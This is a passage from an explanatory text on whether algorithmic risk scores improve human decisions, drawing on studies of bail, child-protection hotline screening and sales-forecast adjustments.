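The best way to divide chest X-rays between radiologists and an AI depended on how bad a missed diagnosis is compared with a false alarm. Bail decisions involve a similar comparison, and people disagree strongly about it.

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial or must first deposit money, called bail. Defendants who can't pay stay in jail, although no court has convicted them. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man who faced drug, gun and traffic charges in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he could not pay $7,500 in bail. Even a few days in jail can make someone lose their job, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. But a defendant who goes home may not return to court or may commit a new crime.

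Many courts give the judge a risk score, which adds up points for facts such as earlier convictions and missed court dates to predict how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. The score cannot determine how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail, which is a value judgment.

### Two judges and a 20% risk

Suppose two judges agree that a defendant has a 20% chance of committing a crime if released. Judge A thinks that releasing someone who then commits a crime is 3 times as bad as jailing someone who would have committed no crime, and Judge B thinks it is 6 times as bad.

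| | Expected harm of release | Expected harm of jail | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 20% × 3 = 0.6 | 80% × 1 = 0.8 | Release |
| Judge B | 20% × 6 = 1.2 | 80% × 1 = 0.8 | Jail |

A judge who considers a wrongful release k times as bad as a needless jailing should jail anyone whose risk is above 1/(1 + k). That threshold is 25% for Judge A and about 14% for Judge B. A better score would change a judge's decision only if it moved the estimate across that judge's threshold. If the true risk were 22%, both judges would decide as before.

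The defendant's later behavior can't show which judge was right. If Judge A releases five such defendants and one commits a crime, the prediction was accurate, but Judge B will still think A should have jailed them all.

### Outcomes that only release reveals

A court learns how a defendant would behave on release only if the judge releases the defendant. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions select which outcomes anyone can observe. The problem is smaller in breast screening, where doctors eventually learn whether most women had cancer, whether or not the radiologist recalled them.

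This makes the feedback one-sided. A judge who releases someone dangerous may read about it in the newspaper, but one who jails someone harmless never finds out. McKay points out that this may make judges harsher. It also makes bail hearings a poor environment for developing intuition by Kahneman and Klein's standard.

Researchers have the same difficulty. To compare a judge with an algorithm, they need to know what would have happened if people the judge jailed had been released, as the algorithm recommended. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranges from 0%, if one assumes that all of the jailed defendants would have caused trouble, to 98%, if one assumes that none would have.

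### Separating skill from leniency

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges received two risk scores, each from 1 to 6, and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

A judge may override the algorithm because they think it has misjudged the defendant's risk, or because they agree about the risk but disagree about whether it is acceptable. Only the first kind of override tests the judge's skill at predicting risk. A lenient judge will usually see more misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) among released defendants than a strict one, even if both predict equally well.

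The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 85% with the lowest scores. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in leniency would release people in the same order and have the same misconduct rate, so any difference in the rates must come from how the judge and the algorithm rank defendants.

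That still leaves the missing outcomes. Judges worked in shifts, so which judge a defendant got was effectively random, and each judge saw a similar mix of people. The researchers used this as follows:

1. They took all defendants below some risk score and worked out, for each judge, what share the judge released and how many of those committed misconduct.
2. They drew a line through the 62 results and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates the misconduct rate if everyone below that score went free.
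3. They repeated this for a range of scores, which gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants from about 13.5% to 15.9%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although that figure has a margin of error of nearly 30 percentage points.

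All of these judges saw the algorithm's advice, so the study shows that about nine in ten failed to achieve synergy. It can't show whether there was augmentation, because no judge decided without the advice.

The method relies on extending the line correctly. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed either the best or the worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

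### What the better judges used

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. The division is loose, since the stronger group includes any judge with more than a 10% chance of beating the algorithm. Even so, the stronger judges reduced misconduct by 1.5 points on average compared with the algorithm, while the weaker judges increased it by 3.5 points.

Neither years of experience nor a law degree predicted which group a judge was in, but former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the algorithm used.

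The main difference seems to be how they used contextual information. In this city, this information came mostly from a written report, because judges usually decided before the video hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. The report described the charges in detail and listed warnings from court staff, for instance that the defendant might harm a witness.

The weaker judges were more likely than the stronger ones to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people with warnings in their reports, although these warnings did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less to race, when deciding on money bail.

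The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate hardly changed.

Angelova and colleagues then modeled each group's decisions, much as Lewis Goldberg did with clinicians in 1970. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as most of Goldberg's clinicians had. The stronger judges did better than their model, so they apparently found some of what Meehl called "broken legs," decisive facts that a formula omits.

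Better prediction may not fully explain the stronger judges' results. These judges set money bail less often and were more likely to require supervision or treatment for drug or alcohol problems. If those conditions prevented some misconduct, part of the judges' apparent advantage in prediction came from giving the people they released better help.

### The Dane County trial

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge received the Public Safety Assessment in a random half of the cases and decided the rest without it. The assessment calculates risk scores from nine factors, including the defendant's age and criminal history. Another formula turned the scores into a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the defendant without a deposit.

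The researchers counted two kinds of error. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again if released without it. A false negative is release without cash bail for someone who is then arrested again.

Researchers can't observe a false positive directly, but randomisation lets them measure the change in the number of false positives. Suppose that 750 of 1,000 people in each group would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge releases 600 of those 750 without the advice and 620 with it, the number given unnecessary bail falls from 150 to 130. Researchers can calculate this fall of 20 without knowing who those people are or that the total is 750, as long as the total is the same in both groups.

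The judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but neither kind of error changed significantly, nor did the total, so this evidence does not show that the recommendation improved the judge's decisions.

The algorithm never decided alone in the trial, so the researchers could only calculate upper and lower limits on how well it would have done. Its recommendations would have led to clearly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions, with no clear difference in missed arrests. Llama 3, an older language model given the same facts about each defendant, was also harsher than the judge.

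Whether that makes the judge better overall depends on how much weight each error gets. The judge was clearly better if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed arrest, which implies requiring cash bail only for people with at least a 64% chance of a new arrest. At lower ratios, including those of Judges A and B, the data do not show whether the judge or the algorithm was better. The algorithm was not clearly better at any ratio tested.

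Ben-Michael and colleagues describe these results as an illustration of their method, since they used interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases.

### Why the two studies may disagree

In the mid-Atlantic city the algorithm alone did better than most judges, while in Dane County it did worse on unnecessary bail.

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Built and tested on local defendants | National tool |
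| Judges | 62 | "The same human judge" with and without advice |
| What the judge is compared with | The algorithm's ranking, at the judge's own release rate | The algorithm's actual recommendations |
| What counts as an error | Misconduct by someone released | Unnecessary cash bail, or a new arrest after release without it |
| A defendant who pays bail | Counts as released | Counts as having received cash bail |

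The location and the judges could explain the difference. A tool fitted to local defendants may predict better than a national one. Ben-Michael and colleagues do not say how many judges there were, but their wording suggests only one. If judges vary as much as they did in the other city, a single judge could easily be among the minority who do better than the algorithm.

The third row may matter most. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested only who ranks defendants better, not how strict to be. The Dane County comparison tested both together. An algorithm that ranks defendants well but recommends bail too often could therefore come out ahead in the first comparison but behind in the second.

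The following made-up example has 100 defendants, 25 of whom would be arrested again if released without bail.

| | Bail set | Unnecessary bail | Missed arrests | Total errors | Total if a missed arrest counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Algorithm, as strict as the judge | 25 | 13 | 13 | 26 | 39 |
| Algorithm, as its designers set it | 37 | 22 | 10 | 32 | 42 |

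The algorithm is more accurate than the judge at equal strictness. At the strictness its designers chose, it makes more errors in total than the judge, but does less harm if a missed arrest counts twice as much as the other kind of error.

The Dane County figures resemble the last row in one respect. According to a 2024 version of the paper, the algorithm recommended cash bail and the judge set none in 20.7% of the cases decided without advice. These cases made up about two-thirds of their disagreements. Only about a quarter of the arrestees in the trial were arrested again, so a judge who rejects a recommendation of cash bail will usually be right, even if the algorithm ranks people by risk better than the judge does.

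That version also mentions that the formula behind the recommendation takes into account how much misbehaviour the county will tolerate. The recommendation therefore combines a prediction with a value judgement, and either could cause an error in the total.

### A recommendation that changed decisions without new information

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a case in which the value judgement changed but the prediction did not. From March 2011, Kentucky used a checklist to score each defendant from 0 to 24. Court staff told judges by phone whether the score meant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, with the checklist unchanged, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

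After the law took effect, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk cases decided without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a baseline of 31%, with no similar rise in high-risk cases. Judges could already learn the risk level before the law, so the rise suggests that advice does more than help them predict.

Part of the increase may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges had used it in about 80% of cases before the law. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she attributes a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off to the recommendation itself. Leniency also rose by about 15 points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, and judges could easily recognise these people as low-risk without a checklist.

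Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can now point to the legislature's recommendation, and so receives less blame. In the earlier example, this would be like lowering Judge B's ratio from 6 to 3. B would then release the defendant, even with the same estimate of 20%. Alternatively, judges may have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to follow the recommendation than to give a reason for overriding it, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

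Concern about blame also seems to affect whether judges follow recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed.

The Kentucky legislature could have used the same checklist to make judges stricter. About 90% of cases were below the cut-off of 14 points, but judges had been setting no money bail in only 32%. A cut-off of about 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing. Both cut-offs are consistent with the same predictions, and choosing between them means deciding how much risk to accept.

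The effect on incarceration may have been smaller than the effect on bail decisions, since some defendants who avoided money bail after the law could presumably have paid it. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the advice.

Even without a recommendation, a score might change how a judge weighs different concerns by drawing attention to risk and away from the others. Ben Green and Yiling Chen have run experiments on how much weight people give to risk. They state their conclusion in the title of one paper, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, which is cited in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022).

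Such a shift could cancel the benefit of a better prediction. Suppose Judge A underestimates the defendant's risk at 10%, and a score corrects this to 20%. A would still release the defendant if A kept treating a wrongful release as 3 times as bad as a wrongful detention. But if seeing the score also raises that ratio to 6, A jails the defendant. The decision is then worse by the values A held before seeing the score, even though the prediction is better.

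### Whether accuracy is the right measure

Angelova and colleagues argue that accuracy is a fair test of bail decisions because the law narrows the goal. Judges in the city they studied must release most defendants while minimising misconduct, and may consider a fact about a defendant only if it bears on that risk. If two judges release the same number of defendants and one judge's defendants commit less misconduct, that judge has done better, however much one values liberty.

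They also checked whether the judges who seemed less accurate had other goals. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before. About a third of judges had smaller gaps between white and non-white defendants of equal risk than the algorithm would have had. But the more accurate judges tended to be the fairer ones, so concern for racial fairness does not explain the less accurate judges' errors.

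This argument works well for ranking defendants, but the law leaves open how many to release. The judges' release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%. By the study's estimates, releasing everyone would have freed about 6,400 more defendants and lowered the share of released defendants who committed misconduct from 15.9% to 14.7%. But because more people would have been free, the number who committed misconduct would have risen from about 5,000 to 5,600 over the whole period. The uncertainty in the 5,600 is larger than this increase, but even an exact number could not settle whether freeing the additional defendants is worth the additional misconduct.

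On the opposing view, accuracy misses much of what matters in a decision about someone's liberty. A misconduct rate treats defendants with the same risk as interchangeable, although a month in jail may make one lose a job and another lose custody of a child. A judge who releases the parent and jails someone with a slightly lower risk will look less skilled, but may have caused less harm. The law in this city doesn't let judges reason that way. Angelova and colleagues accept that if some judges do so anyway, the results show that those judges failed to follow the legal mandate, but not necessarily that they predicted badly.

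The Dane County measure has a different limitation, which is that it doesn't distinguish bail that prevents a crime from bail that doesn't. It counts cash bail as correct whenever the defendant would have been arrested if released without it, even if the defendant pays the bail and is arrested anyway.

Some reasons for keeping a judge have nothing to do with error rates. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the Dane County trial, mentions human agency and accountability. An algorithm that predicts better does not replace a defendant's ability to challenge a judge's reasons on appeal or, in some places, voters' ability to remove a judge.

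Accuracy is a better measure of a decision the more the law has settled which values the decision should serve, which makes bail a favourable case. At sentencing, judges may pursue several goals, and algorithms often address only some of them. Angelova and colleagues note that this makes it hard to measure whether a judge's discretion improves the result.

### What disputed values predict

Disputed values do not predict whether a person will estimate risk better or worse than an algorithm. That depends on the algorithm's quality, what else the person knows and whether they can tell useful facts from distracting ones. Only a minority of judges in the same city, given the same advice, could tell those facts apart.

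They do predict that people will disagree about whether AI advice has improved the decisions. In the example with 100 defendants, the algorithm as its designers set it was worse than the judge under one set of weights and better under another, though its predictions were the same in both cases. A claim of augmentation or synergy in such a decision is incomplete without the weights given to each kind of error, unless one party does better on both.

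Disputed values also make the form of the advice more important. A judge who is given a probability still has to decide how much risk to accept, while a recommendation already includes someone else's decision about that. This may be desirable, since an elected legislature arguably has a better claim than 62 individual judges to make that decision for a community. But the public can debate the choice only if the court publishes the cut-off for its recommendations separately from the score.

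## Child-protection hotlines and scattered records

Like a bail judge, a child-protection worker has to predict what someone will do if the authorities leave them alone. The worker starts from a phone call about a child who may be in danger, and has only minutes to search what may be years of records on the family.

US agencies receive about four million reports of suspected child maltreatment a year and cannot visit every family. An unnecessary investigation intrudes on a family and can stigmatise it, while a missed one can leave a child with someone who is hurting them. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) looked at children in California whom investigators first confirmed as maltreated between 2014 and 2019. Most had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

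### What the score summarises and what only the worker hears

In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, a hotline worker writes down what the caller says. A team of about five social workers usually discusses the report on the next weekday morning. One member looks things up while another takes notes. They agree on what to do after an average of about 11 minutes, and they send an investigator to about 30% of families.

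The reports are often ambiguous. In one case, the caller had heard that someone involved once used heroin. Nobody knew how much the father drank or whether a safe was locked, according to the notes, and the team took no action.

The county's algorithm estimates how likely the agency is to place a child in foster care within two years. It combines several hundred facts from administrative records into a score from 1 to 20. The chance of placement is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. Most of the algorithm's predictive power comes from records of past contact between child protection and the child or other household members. For a random pair of children, only one of whom later goes into foster care, the algorithm gives that child the higher risk 76% of the time.

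The score uses nothing from the new report, so a child with no history gets a low score even if the caller describes sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. A long history leads to a high score even if the caller describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect. The team therefore has contextual information that the algorithm lacks. The team could look up almost everything the algorithm uses, but the algorithm has processed all of it before the meeting starts.

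### Fewer injuries without more investigations

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. For randomly selected families, the team could see the score after hearing the report read aloud. For the rest, the team decided as usual. Teams didn't have to use the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

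To measure harm, the researchers used statewide hospital records. They combined six kinds of visit into an index: urgent admissions, injuries, preventable emergency visits, visits involving drugs or alcohol, deliberate injuries and confirmed maltreatment.

| Outcome | Change when teams could see the score |
|---|---|
| Hospital admissions for injury | 21% fewer |
| Harm index | 0.05 standard deviations lower |
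| Children in the worst 1% of the harm index | 60% fewer |
| Share of children investigated | No clear change |

This is an example of augmentation, measured by what happened to the children. An earlier version of the paper reported a larger fall in injury admissions (29%) because it covered only children referred in the first year, whom the researchers could follow for longer.

The evidence for this result is fairly weak. If the score had no effect, a difference in the index at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The researchers chose in advance which kinds of hospital visit to include, but not how to combine them into the index. The 60% fall amounts to only about 20 children, and the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance either.

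Without the score, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children suffered more harm than other children. These gaps were about half as large when teams had the score, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Teams without the score investigated Black children much more often than other children with similar predicted risk. Teams with the score investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, with no detectable rise in harm. But fewer than 200 children in the trial, about 4%, were Black, so the trial could have missed a moderate rise.

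### Better choices among children with similar scores

The teams investigated high-scoring children about as often with the risk score as without it, even though the obvious way to use the score is to investigate the children who score highest.

Outcomes can still improve if teams choose better among children with similar scores. Suppose that 10 of 100 reported children will be injured unless someone investigates, and that an investigation always prevents the injury. If a team investigates 30 children, including 3 of those 10, the other 7 will be injured. Choosing a different 30 that includes 5 of the 10 would reduce the number injured to 5.

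The earlier version of the paper gives evidence that this happened. The researchers assigned families at random, so the children in the two groups faced the same danger at the start. Among children whom nobody investigated, later harm was 0.07 standard deviations lower when the team had the score. This difference is only borderline significant, but it suggests that teams with the score had picked out more of the children in danger. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when they did not.

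The change was largest at the top of the scale. Without the score, uninvestigated children who would have scored 20 came to almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. With the score, harm to this uninvestigated group was close to average, although teams investigated the same share of children at that level. The teams seem to have become better at telling which of the highest-risk children did not need an investigation.

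### Did the score free attention for other facts?

Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on facts the score did not contain, such as who has custody now and whether something in the home has recently changed. If so, the score improved decisions by helping teams use their own information, which Grimon and Mills call complementary to the algorithm's.

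Their evidence comes partly from the teams' notes. Mentions of custody or of several children rose from 59% of cases to 63%, and words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", rose from 65% to 69%. The first increase falls just short of statistical significance. The researchers also chose these words to fit their theory, after two more open-ended methods of analysing the text had found no pattern. Some of the words refer to the past, and a team may mention a family's history only because it has just read out a score based on that history.

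A better test is whether the score helped more in difficult cases, where attention is scarcest. The researchers used three signs of difficulty.

| Sign of a difficult case | Share of children | Change in harm index, other cases | Change in harm index, difficult cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes express uncertainty | 52% | +0.02 | −0.14 |
| Discussion lasted 15 minutes or more | 27% | −0.02 | −0.12 |
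| Recent hospital visit of a kind linked to maltreatment | 16% | −0.01 | −0.37 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the difficult cases, as expected if the score helps by freeing attention. However, the children in these cases suffered more harm without the score, so there was more to prevent. Any aid that improved the teams' choices might therefore have produced the same pattern.

There is little sign that the score saved the teams time, since discussions were about as long with it as without it. Teams may have spent any time they saved on the new report, but Grimon and Mills also note that reviewing family history was usually only a short part of the discussion, and that workers still had to read the history for context.

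Another possible explanation is that the score, whatever its value, reminded teams to think about the family's history. The researchers say they cannot rule this out. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of recorded discussions, found that caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. That counts somewhat against the idea that any score works as a reminder.

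The teams may also have considered which children a visit would help, not just which were at most risk. Another visit may achieve little if investigators have already visited a family many times. A visit may help more when a child has a moderate score but a new adult in the home whom nobody has checked. A score can help a team spot such cases by showing what is normal for the family, but the trial did not measure how much each child would benefit from a visit.

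### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires some investigations and forbids others regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest predicted risk.

The researchers assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that if a team had investigated a child but the algorithm would not have, skipping the investigation would have done no harm. Even so, when investigations were assumed to have realistic effects, teams with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone, though the difference was within the margin of error. The trial is therefore good evidence of augmentation, but only suggestive evidence of synergy.

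Relying on the algorithm alone would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did, with no sign that this would have reduced harm to those children compared with teams that had the score.

### The Northampton trial

A second randomised trial found a more direct effect. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. The supervisors saw either the usual case records alone or those records plus a risk score.

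| | Colorado trial | Northampton trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw the score | Teams deciding which families to investigate | Supervisors deciding which cases need closer scrutiny |
| Response to the highest predicted risk | No more investigations | More services and foster-care placements |
| Evidence of benefit | Fewer hospital admissions for injury | Fewer later reports of maltreatment |
| Racial disparities | Fewer investigations of low-scoring Black children | No evidence that they widened |

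In Northampton, little changed for children at lower predicted risk. The score seems to have directed the agency's effort towards particular children, much as the AI in the Swedish screening trial directed radiologists' reading towards particular mammograms. In Colorado, the score seems to have changed which facts people considered within a case. Both can reduce harm, but directing effort towards particular children depends more on the score being right, because a child with a wrongly low score gets less attention.

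The decisions also differed. The Colorado teams chose whether to send an investigator, and the law partly determined that choice. If supervisors in Northampton had more freedom to add services in a case, they would have found it easier to act on a high score.

Two further evaluations suggest that such effects do not always occur. *Algorithms and Decision-making* (Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, 2025) evaluated a similar tool at another agency. According to Grimon and Mills, an earlier version of that study found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but the trial was too small to detect effects on children. The pandemic also disrupted the trial, and families who were reported again could switch between groups.

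Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large western county where, because of a software quirk, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. From about 130,000 records, they estimate that the score led teams to investigate somewhat fewer low-risk reports and to take a less intrusive approach to more of those they did investigate. It made no difference to higher-risk reports, and the effects faded over time. Grimon and Mills found no clear sign of fading in Colorado, but their trial lasted only 17 months.

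### When the displayed score was wrong

A team that relies on a summary of the records may not notice when the summary is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) could test this because a technical fault had made a child-protection hotline's tool display some wrong scores.

The workers changed their decisions after the agency introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the workers drew on experience and outside information to investigate cases with low scores.

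Synergy requires this ability to tell whether the person or the AI is wrong. The students in Skitka's experiment mostly lacked it when their automated aid failed, although their gauges showed the right answer. The hotline workers had a reason to look beyond the score on every call, because the score did not reflect what the caller had said.

However, the finding only compares rates, and workers can override wrong scores more often than right ones while still following many wrong ones. "Wrong" here also means distorted by the fault. Such an error may be easy to notice, for instance if a family with extensive records gets a very low score. A correctly calculated score can also mislead, perhaps because nobody reported earlier abuse, and workers would then find no warning in the records.

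### Poor families and imperfect measures of harm

Critics object that poor families appear in administrative records more often, partly because they have more contact with public agencies. An algorithm trained on those records may give a family a higher risk score just because it has had more of this contact. Predicting foster care placement adds to the problem because the agency itself decides on placement, and its past decisions may have been biased.

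Grimon and Mills reply that the score also predicts hospital visits, which the agency does not control, and does so within each of the main racial, ethnic and income groups. Workers without the score consult the same records, so the practical question is whether they judge families more fairly with it. The Colorado results are encouraging, but Haim and Vaithianathan describe mixed evidence elsewhere. In one state, investigations of poorer families rose in some counties that adopted such tools, while disparities fell in others.

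Hospital visits are an imperfect measure of harm because they miss most emotional abuse and any injury that nobody treats, and many have nothing to do with maltreatment. Random assignment deals with part of this problem, since unrelated accidents should be equally common in both groups. The score could also have reduced hospital visits without reducing harm, by making parents afraid to take children to hospital. But visits for COVID and less urgent problems did not fall, nor did the total number of visits.

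Later reports of maltreatment, the measure in Northampton, are harder to interpret. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the human services department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, says its algorithm stopped predicting them because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. Reports may also fall because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom teachers or neighbours would report, so a lower count alone does not prove that the child is safer.

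Foster care itself seriously harms some families. Whether decisions improved in Northampton therefore depends partly on how one weighs additional placements against fewer reports, just as judging bail decisions depends on how one weighs jail against new crimes. The Colorado trial avoids much of this dispute over values because harm fell while the number of investigations stayed about the same.

### Why a score could help here

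The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment had already looked at the image that the AI assessed, so they learned little from its advice. The Colorado teams had access to almost every record behind the score, but 11 minutes was too short to go through them all. When the relevant facts are scattered, people can learn something new from a summary even if they have access to all of those facts. A large volume of information therefore predicts a benefit if the AI can condense it into something relevant and people do not have time to read it themselves.

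The score helped most when the notes expressed uncertainty. This is compatible with the usual view that ambiguity calls for human judgement, because people still interpreted the ambiguous report while the algorithm summarised records that did not depend on it. If the algorithm had also been used to interpret the report, the ambiguity might have made its advice worse.

This division of work may help explain why the Dane County bail trial found no clear gain. Its assessment summarized only nine factors and came with a recommendation. The Colorado teams got a score without a recommendation, and they only had to choose better which families to investigate, since the number of investigations hardly changed. They also decided in groups, while the bail trial, according to Grimon and Mills, involved a single judge. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time. The bail trial was also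 small enough to miss a modest improvement, so the two results may not conflict.

Newer AI could change who has which information, because a language model can read the report itself. *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare* (2026) compared predictions by ChatGPT and 581 social workers about 12 anonymised referrals. ChatGPT was more accurate than the average social worker on 11 of them, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. The study tested ChatGPT and individual social workers working alone, whereas a hotline team can pool several people's judgements and look up information missing from the referral.

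## Forecasts of sales and world events in unprecedented conditions

Child-protection scores work because most newly reported families resemble families already in the records. Forecasters often face conditions that past records cover poorly, and they later find out whether they were right, so forecasting is a useful test of whether AI assistance helps in new conditions.

Conditions can be new in different ways. Suppose an ice-cream company uses a formula to predict next month's sales from past sales.

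- **A new fact that the human knows.** A supermarket has told the sales manager that it will stop stocking the brand. The formula has no access to this.
- **A new situation for both.** The government announces the country's first tax on frozen desserts. Neither the manager nor the formula has any experience of one.
- **A changed environment.** Many customers have started taking weight-loss drugs. The formula still predicts from last summer's habits, and nothing in its output shows that they have changed.

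The usual view, that humans should take over when conditions are new, treats these alike.

### Lost customers, promotions and tinkering

Many companies forecast demand for each product with software that extrapolates past sales. Planners then adjust some of the forecasts. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 such forecasts from four companies with actual sales. The adjustments improved average accuracy in three of the four. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy more than small ones, which often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

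*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), a working paper for the same project, gives detailed figures for 1,536 products. Three of the four companies manufactured drugs, food or household goods, and their planners adjusted between 61% and 92% of the monthly forecasts. The fourth was a retailer whose planners adjusted about a tenth of its weekly forecasts. Errors in the table are percentages of actual sales, and the means exclude the most extreme cases.

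| | Adjustments | Mean error, formula | Mean error, adjusted | Median error, formula | Median error, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29% | 40% | 20% | 18% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 47% | 27% | 21% | 16% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32% | 65% | 21% | 43% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 41% | 29% | 25% | 21% |

Downward adjustments made forecasts more accurate at both kinds of company. The manufacturers' upward adjustments slightly reduced the median error but raised the mean, so a minority of them must have made forecasts much worse. The planners always saw the formula's forecast first, so the study could not measure how well they would have forecast without it.

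In a made-up example, a formula predicts sales of 1,000 crates, but a customer who normally buys 300 crates a month has just cancelled. Sales are now equally likely to be 600, 700 or 800 crates. Lowering the forecast to 700 would reduce the average error from 300 crates to 67.

Now suppose that no customer has cancelled, and sales are equally likely to be 900, 1,000 or 1,100 crates. The planner notices that sales rose in the last two months and raises the forecast from 1,000 to 1,050. If the rise was chance, the adjustment increases the average error from 67 crates to 83. But it halves the error whenever sales reach 1,100, so the planner will sometimes see it work.

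People tinker like this even when they have evidence against it. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment in which people kept adjusting forecasts although a display showed that the changes were costing them money. The software at the four companies did not make it easy to see whether past adjustments had helped.

The size of an adjustment partly reflects how good the planner's information is, because people are reluctant to make a large change based on a rumour. The manufacturers' large upward adjustments were in the right direction 74% of the time, meaning that sales were higher than the formula's forecast, compared with 55% for small ones. Their large downward adjustments were in the right direction 79% of the time, compared with 63% for small ones. The retailer's small upward adjustments were in the right direction only 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss.

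### Why upward adjustments did worse

Fildes and colleagues attribute the weak results of upward adjustments mainly to optimism. Promotions were the most common reason for an adjustment at most of the companies, and staff who plan a promotion tend to expect too much of it. The effect of a promotion may also be harder to judge than the loss of a customer, because a planner can look up how much the customer used to buy but has to guess how many shoppers a discount will attract.

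Some of the upward errors may have been deliberate. The retailer's planners often confused how much they expected to sell with how much they wanted in stock, and planners who worry about running out will want more stock than they expect to sell. The error measure also exaggerates the difference. A forecast can be 300% too high but never more than 100% too low, so a failed upward adjustment can look far worse than a failed downward one. This asymmetry doesn't explain why upward adjustments were more often in the wrong direction.

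Fildes and colleagues tested several remedies on data they had set aside. Cancelling the smallest half of the adjustments did not improve accuracy overall, so small adjustments seem to waste time more than they reduce accuracy, and large upward misjudgements cause most of the harm. Fitting a second formula to set the weight given to each planner's adjustment worked better. For the retailer's upward adjustments, this reduced the mean error from 48% to 27%, which was lower than the original formula's 30%. For the manufacturers' upward adjustments, it reduced the mean error from 43% to 33%, about the same as with no adjustment.

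A reliable new fact gives the human an advantage, as in Meehl's example of the broken leg. But the person who knows the fact may not be the best judge of how much it should change the forecast.

### A good assistant and a deliberately poor one

Most information about world events is public, unlike a sales planner's news about a customer. An AI may have processed more of this public information than any human forecaster, so it is less clear what a person can add to these forecasts.

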